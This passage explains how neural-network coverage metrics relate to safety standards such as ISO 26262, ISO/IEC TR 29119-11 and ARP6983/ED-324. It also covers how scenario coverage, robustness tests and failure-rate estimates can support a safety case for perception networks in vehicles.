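The developer also can't treat A3 as unintended code and delete it. Deleting it wouldn't affect either of the two tests, since A3 outputs 0 on both, but on the input (0, 1) the output of B3 would fall from 8 to 0. Coverage doesn't show whether the deletion would remove an unwanted function or damage a necessary one. Retraining the network wouldn't resolve this, because it would change many other weights and the developer would have to repeat the coverage analysis. The closest equivalent to dead code is a neuron that no input can switch on, which is safe to remove only because it never affects the network's output.

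In aviation, developers derive tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to find what the requirements or tests left out. Coverage-guided tools for neural networks instead start with an uncovered neuron and generate an input to cover it, so they can close a gap without anyone learning why it existed. With the oracle that Sun and colleagues use, such tests can reveal wrong answers near known images, but they are unlikely to reveal a missing requirement.

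The check that every requirement has tests carries over better to neural networks. A developer can list the conditions in which a network has to work, such as rain or darkness, and check that the test set includes each one. If the test set has no images taken at night, the developer knows to collect some.

### ISO 26262 and road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the main standard for preventing accidents caused by malfunctioning electronics and software in cars. It classifies risks by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. The standard gives each method a degree of recommendation that depends on the ASIL, as Salay and Czarnecki explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). They count 83 software methods, only three of which are structural coverage metrics for individual software units. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) slightly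 overstates the standard's position by describing it as requiring statement coverage at ASIL A and MC/DC at ASIL D.

The coverage clause is meant to evaluate whether the test cases are complete and to demonstrate that the software has no unintended functions. Developers measure how well the tests cover both the requirements and the code. If structural coverage is too low, they must either add tests or give a rationale. The reasoning is similar to that of DO-178C.

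Salay and Czarnecki checked which of the standard's software requirements would work for machine learning, and identified two main obstacles. The first is that the standard assumes a complete specification, but nobody can write a complete set of rules for what counts as a pedestrian. A training set is no substitute, because its examples are limited in number and may not be representative. The second is that people can't readily interpret what a neural network has learned.

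To estimate the effect of each obstacle, they calculated the share of the recommended methods that would still be usable, counting highly recommended methods twice:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but the software is interpretable | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but the software is not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

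Verification here means methods such as inspecting the design or proving its properties. The 97% figure reflects only whether testers can carry out a method, so it doesn't show that they hardly need to understand a network's internals. They can calculate the coverage of a network that nobody understands, but explaining why a neuron pair is uncovered is much harder.

Salay and Czarnecki conclude that the coverage clause doesn't apply directly to machine learning, but that similar metrics can achieve its intent. For neural networks, they give neuron coverage and the MC/DC-style criteria of Sun and colleagues as examples. Branch coverage and MC/DC work without adaptation for decision trees, which reach an answer through explicit yes-or-no questions.

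Their adapted clause keeps the original wording and adds the condition that any new tests must comply with the requirements for the data set. This would exclude many of the inputs that coverage-guided tools produce. For example, if the data set must contain only realistic images from a car's camera, a tester couldn't raise coverage with the completely white driving scenes that Harel-Canada and colleagues found.

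The adapted clause still refers to the standard's original table of statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC. It doesn't specify which network criterion should replace each of these, or at which ASIL. A developer could therefore choose neuron coverage, reach 100% with a handful of images and claim to have followed the clause. Sign-sign coverage, on the other hand, could be too demanding. The largest of the ten MNIST networks tested by Sun and colleagues only reads handwritten digits, yet 13.3% of its neuron pairs were uncovered. Each of those roughly 3,000 pairs would need a new test or a rationale.

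In addition to internal coverage, Salay and Czarnecki amend an earlier clause so that developers have to check how well the data cover the range of possible inputs, to compensate for the incomplete specification. They also add a requirement to analyse why each test passed or failed, because a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason, such as recognising pedestrians by the pavement they usually stand on.

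They also point out a conflict that no coverage metric can resolve. ISO 26262 treats every failed test of ordinary software as serious, because a programmer can correct any error on a known input. A trained network usually gets some of its test images wrong, so developers need to decide how many errors are acceptable.

The researchers proposed these adaptations, which are not part of ISO 26262. They worked from the 2011 edition, and ISO published a second edition later in 2018. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a separate specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

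### Neuron coverage in guidance on testing AI

At least one official document includes coverage metrics for neural networks. Technical report TR 29119-11, published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2020), gives guidelines for testing AI-based systems and lists six: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage. Sign change coverage, for example, is the share of neurons that the tests have switched both on and off.

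The ISO/IEC definition of sign-sign coverage differs from the original by Sun and colleagues. They count a pair of neurons in adjacent layers as covered when both switch on or off and no other neuron in the first one's layer does. Under the ISO/IEC definition, switching a neuron has to make one neuron in the next layer switch while all the others in that next layer stay as they were. The inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) therefore cover two neuron pairs in the toy network under the original definition but none under the ISO/IEC one, because B1 and B3 both switch. The ISO/IEC definition also counts a neuron as covered once it has done this for any one neuron in the next layer, whereas Sun and colleagues count every pair. A developer who reports sign-sign coverage needs to state which definition applies, even when citing an official document.

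TR 29119-11 is a technical report, so it provides information, such as a description of the state of the art, and doesn't set requirements as an international standard can. Developers may use its coverage measures but don't have to, and reaching 100% on one of them doesn't amount to certification. The report discusses the measures' effectiveness separately from their definitions. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, criticises the report for not explaining how valid the metrics are for different kinds of input and network design. It also objects that counting a neuron as activated whenever its output is above zero makes little sense for sigmoid neurons.

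TR 29119-11 dates from November 2020, and ISO/IEC still lists it as published. Its latest review closed on 5 March 2026. Such reviews can lead to a document being confirmed, revised or withdrawn.

ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 42119-2, a newer overview of testing AI systems, in November 2025. As a technical specification, it contains requirements as well as guidance. It explains how to apply the general ISO/IEC software testing standards to AI, and testers choose their methods according to the risks they have identified. Its final draft has a section on specialist coverage measures, separate from the common ones that testers use for other software. A companion specification, TS 42119-3, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and ISO/IEC had a second draft ready for approval in February 2026. Other parts of the series cover red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a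 system misbehave, and systems that generate text from prompts.

### Robustness and the operating domain

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. Its central idea is the *domain*. Wang and colleagues quote a draft of the second part, which defines a domain as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". For a car's camera, these attributes might be the weather, the light and the type of road.

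The second part, published as an international standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), recommends mathematical methods, including some for covering input domains. ISO/IEC note in its introduction that testing can demonstrate statistically that a network maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it takes some form of formal analysis.

The third part covers statistical methods. Its draft of 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires developers to specify the changes that the network should withstand, and to set and justify thresholds for acceptable performance. Test data must be complete and representative, and cover as much of the domain of use as possible. The draft had completed its voting stage, but ISO/IEC still listed it as under development.

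Suppose the domain of a network that reads road signs includes four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three types of road, which makes 36 combinations. A test set with images from 30 of them covers 83% of the combinations. A tester can identify the six missing combinations, such as fog at dusk on a motorway, and photograph signs in those conditions, whereas knowing that a neuron pair is uncovered doesn't show the tester what to photograph.

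The draft also requires developers to compare the network's robustness in each part of the domain with a threshold. Suppose accuracy may fall by no more than 5 percentage points in any combination. If it falls by 2 points in 35 of the 36 combinations and by 40 in the other, the network fails in that one, even though the average loss is only about 3 points.

This approach depends on the developer knowing which conditions matter. If nobody lists low winter sun, a test set without it can appear complete. The draft partly addresses this by having developers break the intended domain down into conditions and also add any conditions that caused failures in real use. Developers must also keep collecting representative data once the network is in use and check it against the same thresholds. Even so, covering every listed condition doesn't rule out adversarial examples.

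The European Union's AI Act (2024) also concentrates on performance and data. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but doesn't prescribe a coverage metric. It lists adversarial examples among the threats cybersecurity measures should address. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to supporting standards.

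### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation bodies are writing a separate standard for machine learning rather than adding neuron coverage to DO-178C. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish why existing standards can't be relied on for AI. SAE will call the new standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE will call it ED-324.

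*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the seventh draft of the standard. According to the committee, engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements, but they can't directly trace the detailed design that a machine produces through training. For the same reason, a developer can't interpret an uncovered neuron pair as a missing requirement or unintended code.

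The committee describes its approach as performance-based, with thresholds and acceptable errors. System-level requirements guide performance, data quality and the development process. The presentation doesn't mention neuron or neuron-pair coverage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also emphasises data in its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). Applicants have to define the system's operating conditions and show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions.

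The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 covers only supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, and the network may not continue learning once it is in use. Developers also can't use the standard for functions above Level C. DO-178C requires MC/DC only at Level A, so the first issue excludes the functions for which conventional software would need MC/DC and doesn't have to define an equivalent for trained networks.

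The standard was still changing when the committee gave its presentation in August 2025. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE lists further documents with target dates of June 2027, including supporting information for ED-324 and an analysis of reinforcement learning.

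## Coverage as evidence in a safety case

None of the standards establishes what a coverage figure proves about a trained network, so a developer who wants to rely on one has to argue for it in the system's safety case. Such arguments can be long, and engineers often draw them as diagrams so that reviewers can see which evidence supports which claim. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use one of the two most popular notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its main elements are:

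- *Goals* are claims, such as "the network reads speed-limit signs reliably enough".
- *Strategies* explain how the developer divides a goal into smaller goals.
- *Assumptions* are statements that the developer takes for granted, such as "the camera is working".
- *Solutions* are items of evidence, such as test results or a mathematical proof.

The diagram starts with one goal at the top and branches downwards until every branch ends in a solution. GSN shows an argument's structure but doesn't test its reasoning, so a well-formed diagram can still contain a bad argument.

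### Where coverage enters a published argument

*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents a GSN argument for neural networks in self-driving cars, along with open-source tools that produce the evidence. A proprietary version of the tools helped improve a motorway driving component that Audi developed.

Their top goal is that the network functions correctly. They assume that the hardware and software have no faults, which leaves only the mistakes that come from the data and the training. Their strategy is to argue for correctness in each phase of the network's life:

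| Phase | Goals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The labels are correct, and the data cover all operating scenarios | Scenario coverage |
| Training and validation | The network is accurate enough in each scenario, and developers understand its decisions | Accuracy by scenario, and measures of which parts of an image influence the answer |
| Testing and generalisation | The network withstands known disturbances and obeys formally specified rules | Performance tests, loss of confidence on disturbed images, formal verification |
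| Operation | The system gives a warning when the training data don't support an answer | A monitor that runs while the network is in use |

The first row uses coverage as evidence about the data. The neurons matter mainly in the last row, where the monitor stores the on-off patterns they produced during training and gives a warning if an input in real use produces a pattern unlike any of them. A coverage-guided tool would respond to an unseen pattern by generating another test, while the monitor's warning is a reason to distrust the network's answer.

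Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram may be incomplete. It also covers only the network, so the safety case for a whole car would need further goals to connect the network's mistakes with harm to people.

### Counting scenarios

To calculate scenario coverage, a developer lists the attributes of the operating environment and the values each can take. Suppose a network has to read road signs in sun, rain and fog, by day, at dusk and at night, and on motorways, town streets and country lanes. Three attributes with three values each give 27 combinations.

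Instead of requiring all the combinations, Cheng and colleagues require every *pair* of values from different attributes, such as fog and night. They call this 2-projection coverage. There are three ways to choose two attributes, and each gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so the total is again 27. But every scenario covers three pairs at once, which means that nine well-chosen scenarios are enough:

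| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | motorway | town | country lane |
| Rain | town | country lane | motorway |
| Fog | country lane | motorway | town |

The two totals are equal only because the example is small. Ten attributes with three values each make 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

The example that comes with the tools has five attributes: weather, day or night, lane, bends and road surface. Their values form 72 combinations and 57 pairs. Six photographs taken near Munich cover 6 of the combinations (8%) and 32 of the pairs (56%). The tool suggests next photographing a right-hand bend on a cloudy night, seen from the inner lane on a dry road, which would add seven pairs and raise pair coverage to 68%.

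The nine scenarios in the table give 100% pairwise coverage but leave 18 combinations untested, including fog at night on a motorway. Each pair of those three conditions is tested, in the scenarios with fog at night in a town, fog on a motorway at dusk, and rain at night on a motorway. A network that fails only when all three conditions coincide would pass every test.

Full coverage also doesn't mean that the data are balanced. Sahu and Carlan (2024) point out in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that a single image can be enough to cover a critical scenario. But one correct answer on a foggy image is very little evidence that the network works in fog.

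### Four attributes of a dependable network

Coverage is only one of the measurements in this approach. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, divide dependability into four attributes:

| Attribute | Meaning | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The network withstands distortion and adversarial changes | Average loss of confidence on altered images |
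| Interpretability | Developers understand important aspects of what the network learned | Share of the influential pixels that lie on the object |
| Completeness | The training data cover all important scenarios | Scenario coverage |
| Correctness | The network does its task without errors | Error score weighted by danger |

For the robustness metric, the tester alters each image in several ways and records the largest drop in the network's confidence. In the paper's example, FGSM reduced a network's confidence that an image showed a car from 0.91 to 0.69. The other two alterations reduced it less, so this image contributes 0.22 to the average.

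The interpretability metric hides small parts of an image to find which ones affect the network's classification. In a picture of a pedestrian, five of the nine influential pixels lay on the person, which gives a score of 56%. The other four lay on the background, so the network may partly have been recognising pedestrians by their surroundings. The correctness metric gives the heaviest penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for empty background and one of the lightest for the reverse mistake.

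The paper also proposes a coverage metric that counts the on-off combinations of every pair or triple of neurons in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs with four combinations each, or 130,560 conditions. Cheng and colleagues prefer this metric to ordinary neuron coverage because a single neuron usually has little connection with the network's final answer.

They treat both coverage metrics as evidence of completeness and correctness, but not of robustness. This is a more limited role than Sun and colleagues intended.

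### Three claims that coverage might support

A developer could put a coverage figure under any of three goals in a safety case, and each needs different additional evidence.

Coverage most directly supports the claim that the test suite was adequate. Anyone with the data can check, for example, that the tests include 95% of the listed pairs of operating conditions. The developer still has to argue that the list is the right one and that 95% is enough.

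To argue that a network is robust, a developer needs the test results as well as the coverage. If the network fails half the tests in a very thorough suite, that is good evidence that the tests were adequate and that the network isn't robust. Coverage can at most help to show that a good result didn't come from easy tests.

A safety case can claim that network B is at least as robust as network A without the developer having to decide how much robustness is enough. Some flaws in the testing method also matter less for a comparison. If a generator misses half of the adversarial examples in both networks, it will still usually rank the networks correctly. But if it misses most of the examples in B and few in A, the ranking may be wrong. The comparison also doesn't show that either network is safe, because both could be dangerously fragile.

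### From coverage to safety, premise by premise

The argument from coverage to safety, by way of robustness, has five premises:

1. The coverage criterion captures behaviour that matters to safety.
2. The test suite covers nearly all of this behaviour.
3. The network failed few of the tests.
4. The failures that the tests look for resemble those that would happen in use.
5. A more robust network makes the whole system safer.

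The argument depends on all five. If an assessor were 90% confident in each, and the five were independent, the assessor's confidence that all five are true would be only 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Huang and colleagues' intuition that high coverage leaves less room for undetected bugs depends on this premise. The training-bias objection from *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* counts against the premise, especially when the developer splits a single collection of photographs into training and test sets, because both sets then have the same gaps. A better neuron metric wouldn't solve this, since the network's neurons may not represent the features missing from the data.

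Boundary coverage and surprise coverage reward inputs unlike the training data, but this helps only if the tester has such inputs. A network may also respond to something new without unusual neuron activity. Scenario coverage is a better defence of coverage as evidence because people list the conditions independently of the network.

People can also leave out relevant conditions when they choose the labels. Sahu and Carlan tested a network that marks the pixels belonging to railway track. The test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels (99.7%), but the weather labels didn't include fog. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, the network's score for how well its markings overlapped with the real track fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The coverage figure didn't reflect this weakness, but a railway engineer could notice that fog was missing by reading the list of labels.

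The bias objection applies only to high coverage. A developer can still infer from low neuron coverage that the tests did not exercise part of what the network learned, provided that some inputs would exercise that part.

A test suite that covers 95% of the conditions gives little assurance if the missing 5% are the dangerous ones. This could easily happen, since photographs of clear days are the easiest to collect. The best response is to list every uncovered condition and explain why it is uncovered, as aviation developers do for untested code.

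Cheng and colleagues let developers exclude impossible combinations of conditions. In their road example, excluding "sunny and night" reduces the number of pairs to cover from 57 to 56. Such exclusions are sensible, but they raise the coverage percentage without adding a test. A developer who excluded fog at night because it is rare would also raise the percentage, but would weaken the safety argument. An independent reviewer should therefore approve each exclusion. Such a review is feasible for a few dozen pairs of conditions, but not for thousands of uncovered neuron pairs.

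A fragile network can pass its tests because the generator made only very small changes to the inputs, as the one-input network from earlier did. The developer can reduce doubt about the passed tests by reporting the distances tested and running a stronger attack. If the network is small enough, a mathematical proof can remove most of that doubt.

Deciding what counts as "few" failures is harder. The adversarial rate is a share of specially constructed test pairs, so a rate of 2% doesn't mean the network will misread 2% of the signs it encounters. The developer therefore can't compare the adversarial rate with a tolerable accident rate.

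Most coverage-guided tests search for adversarial examples, which few vehicles will encounter unless someone attacks them. If the safety case has to address attackers, these tests are relevant without changes. Otherwise, the developer should test disturbances that occur in the operating environment.

Cheng and colleagues applied seven alterations to a set of German traffic signs. For one sign, random noise reduced the network's confidence from 100% to 16.6%. Across the whole set, haze and fog had almost no effect, but snow and FGSM caused larger losses. The alterations were artificial, and a network that works on images with a grey filter may still fail in real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

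A robust network can be consistently wrong, so Yi Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, measure *astuteness*, which requires the answer to stay constant and correct. (Yi Dong is not the Dong who led the study of a hundred networks.) Some mistakes also matter more than others. A car that mistakes a green light for red stops unnecessarily, but one that mistakes red for green may kill someone.

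Dong and colleagues address this difficulty by working backwards from possible accidents. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), experts use guide words such as "no" and "too much" to identify ways the system could deviate from its intended behaviour, and ask what each deviation could cause. They use the results to build a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that would lead to an accident. They can then use the tolerable accident rate to calculate how often each component may fail.

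Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if its camera network and its laser scanner both miss it, and the safety target allows this in one encounter in a million. If the scanner misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the two fail independently, the network can also miss one in 1,000 and the car still meets the target. But suppose each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but only in fog, which accounts for 1% of encounters. Each then misses 10% of the obstacles in fog. Even if their failures within fog are independent, both miss 1% of those obstacles, which is one encounter in 10,000 overall and 100 times the target rate. A robustness figure for the network alone doesn't show how often both fail together. Zhao and colleagues describe such dependence between backup systems as an open problem.

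### Matching metrics to defects

Sahu and Carlan propose that, before using a metric, developers identify the *defect class*, or type of fault, that it can reveal. For example, scenario coverage can reveal that the data omit some of the intended operating conditions, and tests with added noise can reveal sensitivity to noise. If the defect class is not identified, a reviewer cannot tell which failures a coverage figure makes less likely.

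Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a metric and identify the defect class it addresses.
2. Measure it, and collect more data if it falls short of the target.
3. Check whether the network performs worse on the new data, which indicates that the data expose weaknesses.
4. Repeat with other metrics to address other defect classes.

Under one definition, a test set is *adequate* if it uncovers defects from every class that safety engineers have identified as critical. Adequacy then depends on failures as well as coverage, but the list of defect classes, like a list of operating conditions, may be incomplete.

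In a trial with a network that recognises stop signs, the initial test images included no snow. The network missed 3.3% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow. Here, a coverage gap led to a specific weakness that a developer can investigate.

A second result is harder to interpret. The network missed 98.3% of the stop signs in images altered to fill in missing combinations of neuron activity. The network may have a serious weakness, or the altered images may no longer have looked like stop signs.

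They also added a monitor that rejects unusual inputs while the network is in use. Among the snowy images it accepted, the network missed only 7.9% of the signs. The paper doesn't report how many images the monitor rejected, which matters because a car can't ignore most of its camera images whenever it snows.

A set of deliberately difficult images is useful for finding faults, but the 32.6% is not an estimate of how often the network will miss stop signs on the road, because that depends on how often it snows.

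### Estimating how often the network fails

Dong and colleagues distinguish *debug testing*, which looks for as many failures as possible, from *assessment testing*, which estimates how reliable the system is. Coverage-guided tools mostly do the first. For the second, a tester needs an *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The probability of misclassification for a random input is then

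λ = Σ (1 if the network gets x wrong, otherwise 0) × Op(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs and Op(x) is the probability that x is the next one. For continuous inputs the sum becomes an integral.

The same calculation works for groups of inputs. The numbers here are invented:

| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
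| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All conditions | 100% | | 0.38% |

A suite designed for scenario coverage might contain 1,000 images of each condition. The network would fail on about 211 of the 3,000, or 7%, which is 18 times its failure rate in use. But a random sample of 300 images from real use would have a 5% chance of containing no fog at all, even though fog causes more than half of the failures. The best approach is to use scenario coverage to ensure there are enough images to measure the failure rate in each condition, then combine the rates using weights from the operational profile.

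Dong and colleagues add evidence from robustness testing. They estimate what share of each small region of the input space the network gets wrong, then weight the regions by how often inputs from them occur. Earlier research on image datasets found that images with different true labels are at least a certain distance apart, and that this distance is normally several times larger than the changes made to images in robustness studies. All the inputs in a small enough region should therefore have the same correct label, so nobody needs to label each one by hand. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) uses the same two kinds of evidence to calculate an upper bound on the probability of misclassification, with a stated level of confidence.

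Zhao and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the 2019 coverage criteria (Xiaowei Huang and James Sharp), also base their safety case on the probability of failure. They start from what an assessor believes before the network enters service and update this belief as operating data arrive. To be conservative, they assume the worst about anything the assessor's belief leaves open.

For example, suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 1,000 inputs, and the assessor is 50% confident beforehand that the true rate is at most one in 10,000. The network then processes 3,000 inputs from real use without a failure. In the worst case, the rate is exactly one in 10,000 if the assessor is right and just over one in 1,000 if not. The chances of 3,000 successes are 74% and 5% respectively. Confidence that the network meets the requirement is therefore

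(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

If the assessor had started with 90% confidence, the result would be 99%. Coverage could help justify greater initial confidence, and Zhao and colleagues mention coverage-guided testing as a possible source of such evidence. But they describe linking development activities to failure rates in general as an open challenge, and nobody has a formula for turning 95% coverage into a level of confidence. Since the experiments on neuron coverage found no reliable connection with robustness or with finding failures, high coverage would give an assessor little reason to raise the initial figure much.

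Formal verification can link coverage to failure rate, at least in simple cases. Zhao and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line, with a proof that the network's answer stays constant within a certain distance of each known example. If the verified stretches cover 95% of the line, the network fails on at most 5% of inputs, provided the proof is sound and every input in a stretch has the same true label as its example. Coverage limits the failure rate here because the proof applies to every input in the covered part, whereas a test applies to only one.

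The calculation doesn't extend easily to images. If each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels could vary by 0.1 in either direction, the verified region would be at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of all possible images, or about 1 in 10⁵⁴⁸. Most possible images will never occur in use, so the developer again needs an operational profile to know which ones matter.

Operational profiles have problems too. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* argues that estimates of accuracy are trustworthy only if the test images are a random sample from real use, and that most image datasets aren't. It cites a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. All the X-rays from one hospital over a year might serve as a random sample for that hospital if its images change little from year to year, but not necessarily for another hospital.

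Very low failure rates are also impractical to demonstrate by testing alone. The same paper gives a target for road vehicles of at most one failure in 100 million driving hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, with the network and operating conditions unchanged throughout.

### Coverage within AMLAS

Failure estimates and coverage figures both need to be part of a wider safety argument. AMLAS (Hawkins et al., 2021) is guidance on building one for machine learning in autonomous systems. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the network, managing the data, training the network, verifying it and putting it into use. Each stage produces evidence and a GSN argument that explains what the evidence supports.

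In AMLAS, the developer derives requirements for performance and robustness from what the whole system needs to be safe, and then chooses the tests. This order prevents the common mistake of setting a coverage target that serves none of the requirements. AMLAS also treats the completeness of data separately from its balance, and scenario coverage is mainly evidence of completeness. Sahu and Carlan cite AMLAS to support including an argument about the test data in any safety argument for machine learning.

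### A model argument for replacing a network

Suppose a delivery vehicle uses network A to read speed-limit signs, and the developer wants to replace it with network B. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and Dong and colleagues suggest borrowing such principles for machine learning. The top goal could therefore be:

*On the vehicle's approved roads in daylight, replacing A with B does not increase the risk of an accident caused by a misread sign.*

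The argument assumes that A is acceptably safe, that the roads and cameras stay the same and that nobody retrains B after testing it. The strategy is to compare the networks in ordinary use, in each operating condition, under specified disturbances and as part of the vehicle.

| Goal | Main evidence | What coverage contributes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B makes dangerous mistakes no more often than A in ordinary use | Results for both networks on the same random sample of signs from the roads | Nothing directly | The sample isn't random, or B's mistakes are more dangerous |
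| B is not clearly worse in any operating condition | Results for both networks in each condition | Scenario coverage shows which conditions have tests | The list omits a condition, or some conditions have too few images |
| B withstands the specified disturbances at least as well as A | The same images, disturbances, distances and search effort for both networks | Neuron-pair coverage may help to show that the tests weren't trivial | A different attack reverses the ranking, or the disturbances are unrealistic |
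| The vehicle works as safely with B as with A | An updated fault tree and tests of the whole vehicle | Nothing directly | B fails at the same time as the backup system |

Suppose the random sample contains 20,000 signs. A misreads 60 and B misreads 40, including 25 that both misread. A therefore misreads 35 signs that B reads correctly, and B misreads 15 that A reads correctly. If the networks were equally good, a split at least this favourable to B would occur only about 0.3% of the time. This is strong evidence that B makes fewer mistakes overall.

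The developer also has to look at the 15 new mistakes. If 12 of them involve signs partly hidden by hedges, B may be more dangerous than A on country lanes despite its better average. Scenario coverage could be 100% without revealing this if hedges weren't on the list of operating conditions. The random sample revealed the problem here, but the developer would have to rely on the list for a condition too rare to appear in the sample.

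We can judge what a piece of evidence contributes by considering what the safety case would lose without it. If scenario coverage were removed, a reviewer couldn't easily tell whether the developer had tried B in every listed condition, and the second goal would lose much of its support. All four goals would keep their main evidence without neuron-pair coverage, as long as the robustness tests used strong attacks and reported the distances.

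Neuron coverage might still reveal gaps in testing that the other evidence doesn't. If the tests activated nearly all of A's neurons but left many of B's inactive, B might have learned behavior that the tests didn't check. The developer should then look for inputs that activate those neurons. But B may just be a larger network with redundant neurons, so the difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself count against B.

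A's safe driving record doesn't transfer automatically to B either. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Littlewood and colleagues that extends the same cautious method to a failure rate that changes when developers replace a system with one they think is better. A monitor based on A's neuron patterns also has to be rebuilt, because B's neurons will respond differently to the same images. Zhao and colleagues also describe deploying a system under operating restrictions while the evidence is insufficient, then relaxing them as confidence grows. The delivery vehicle could, for example, use B only on the roads with the most test data until B has a record of its own.
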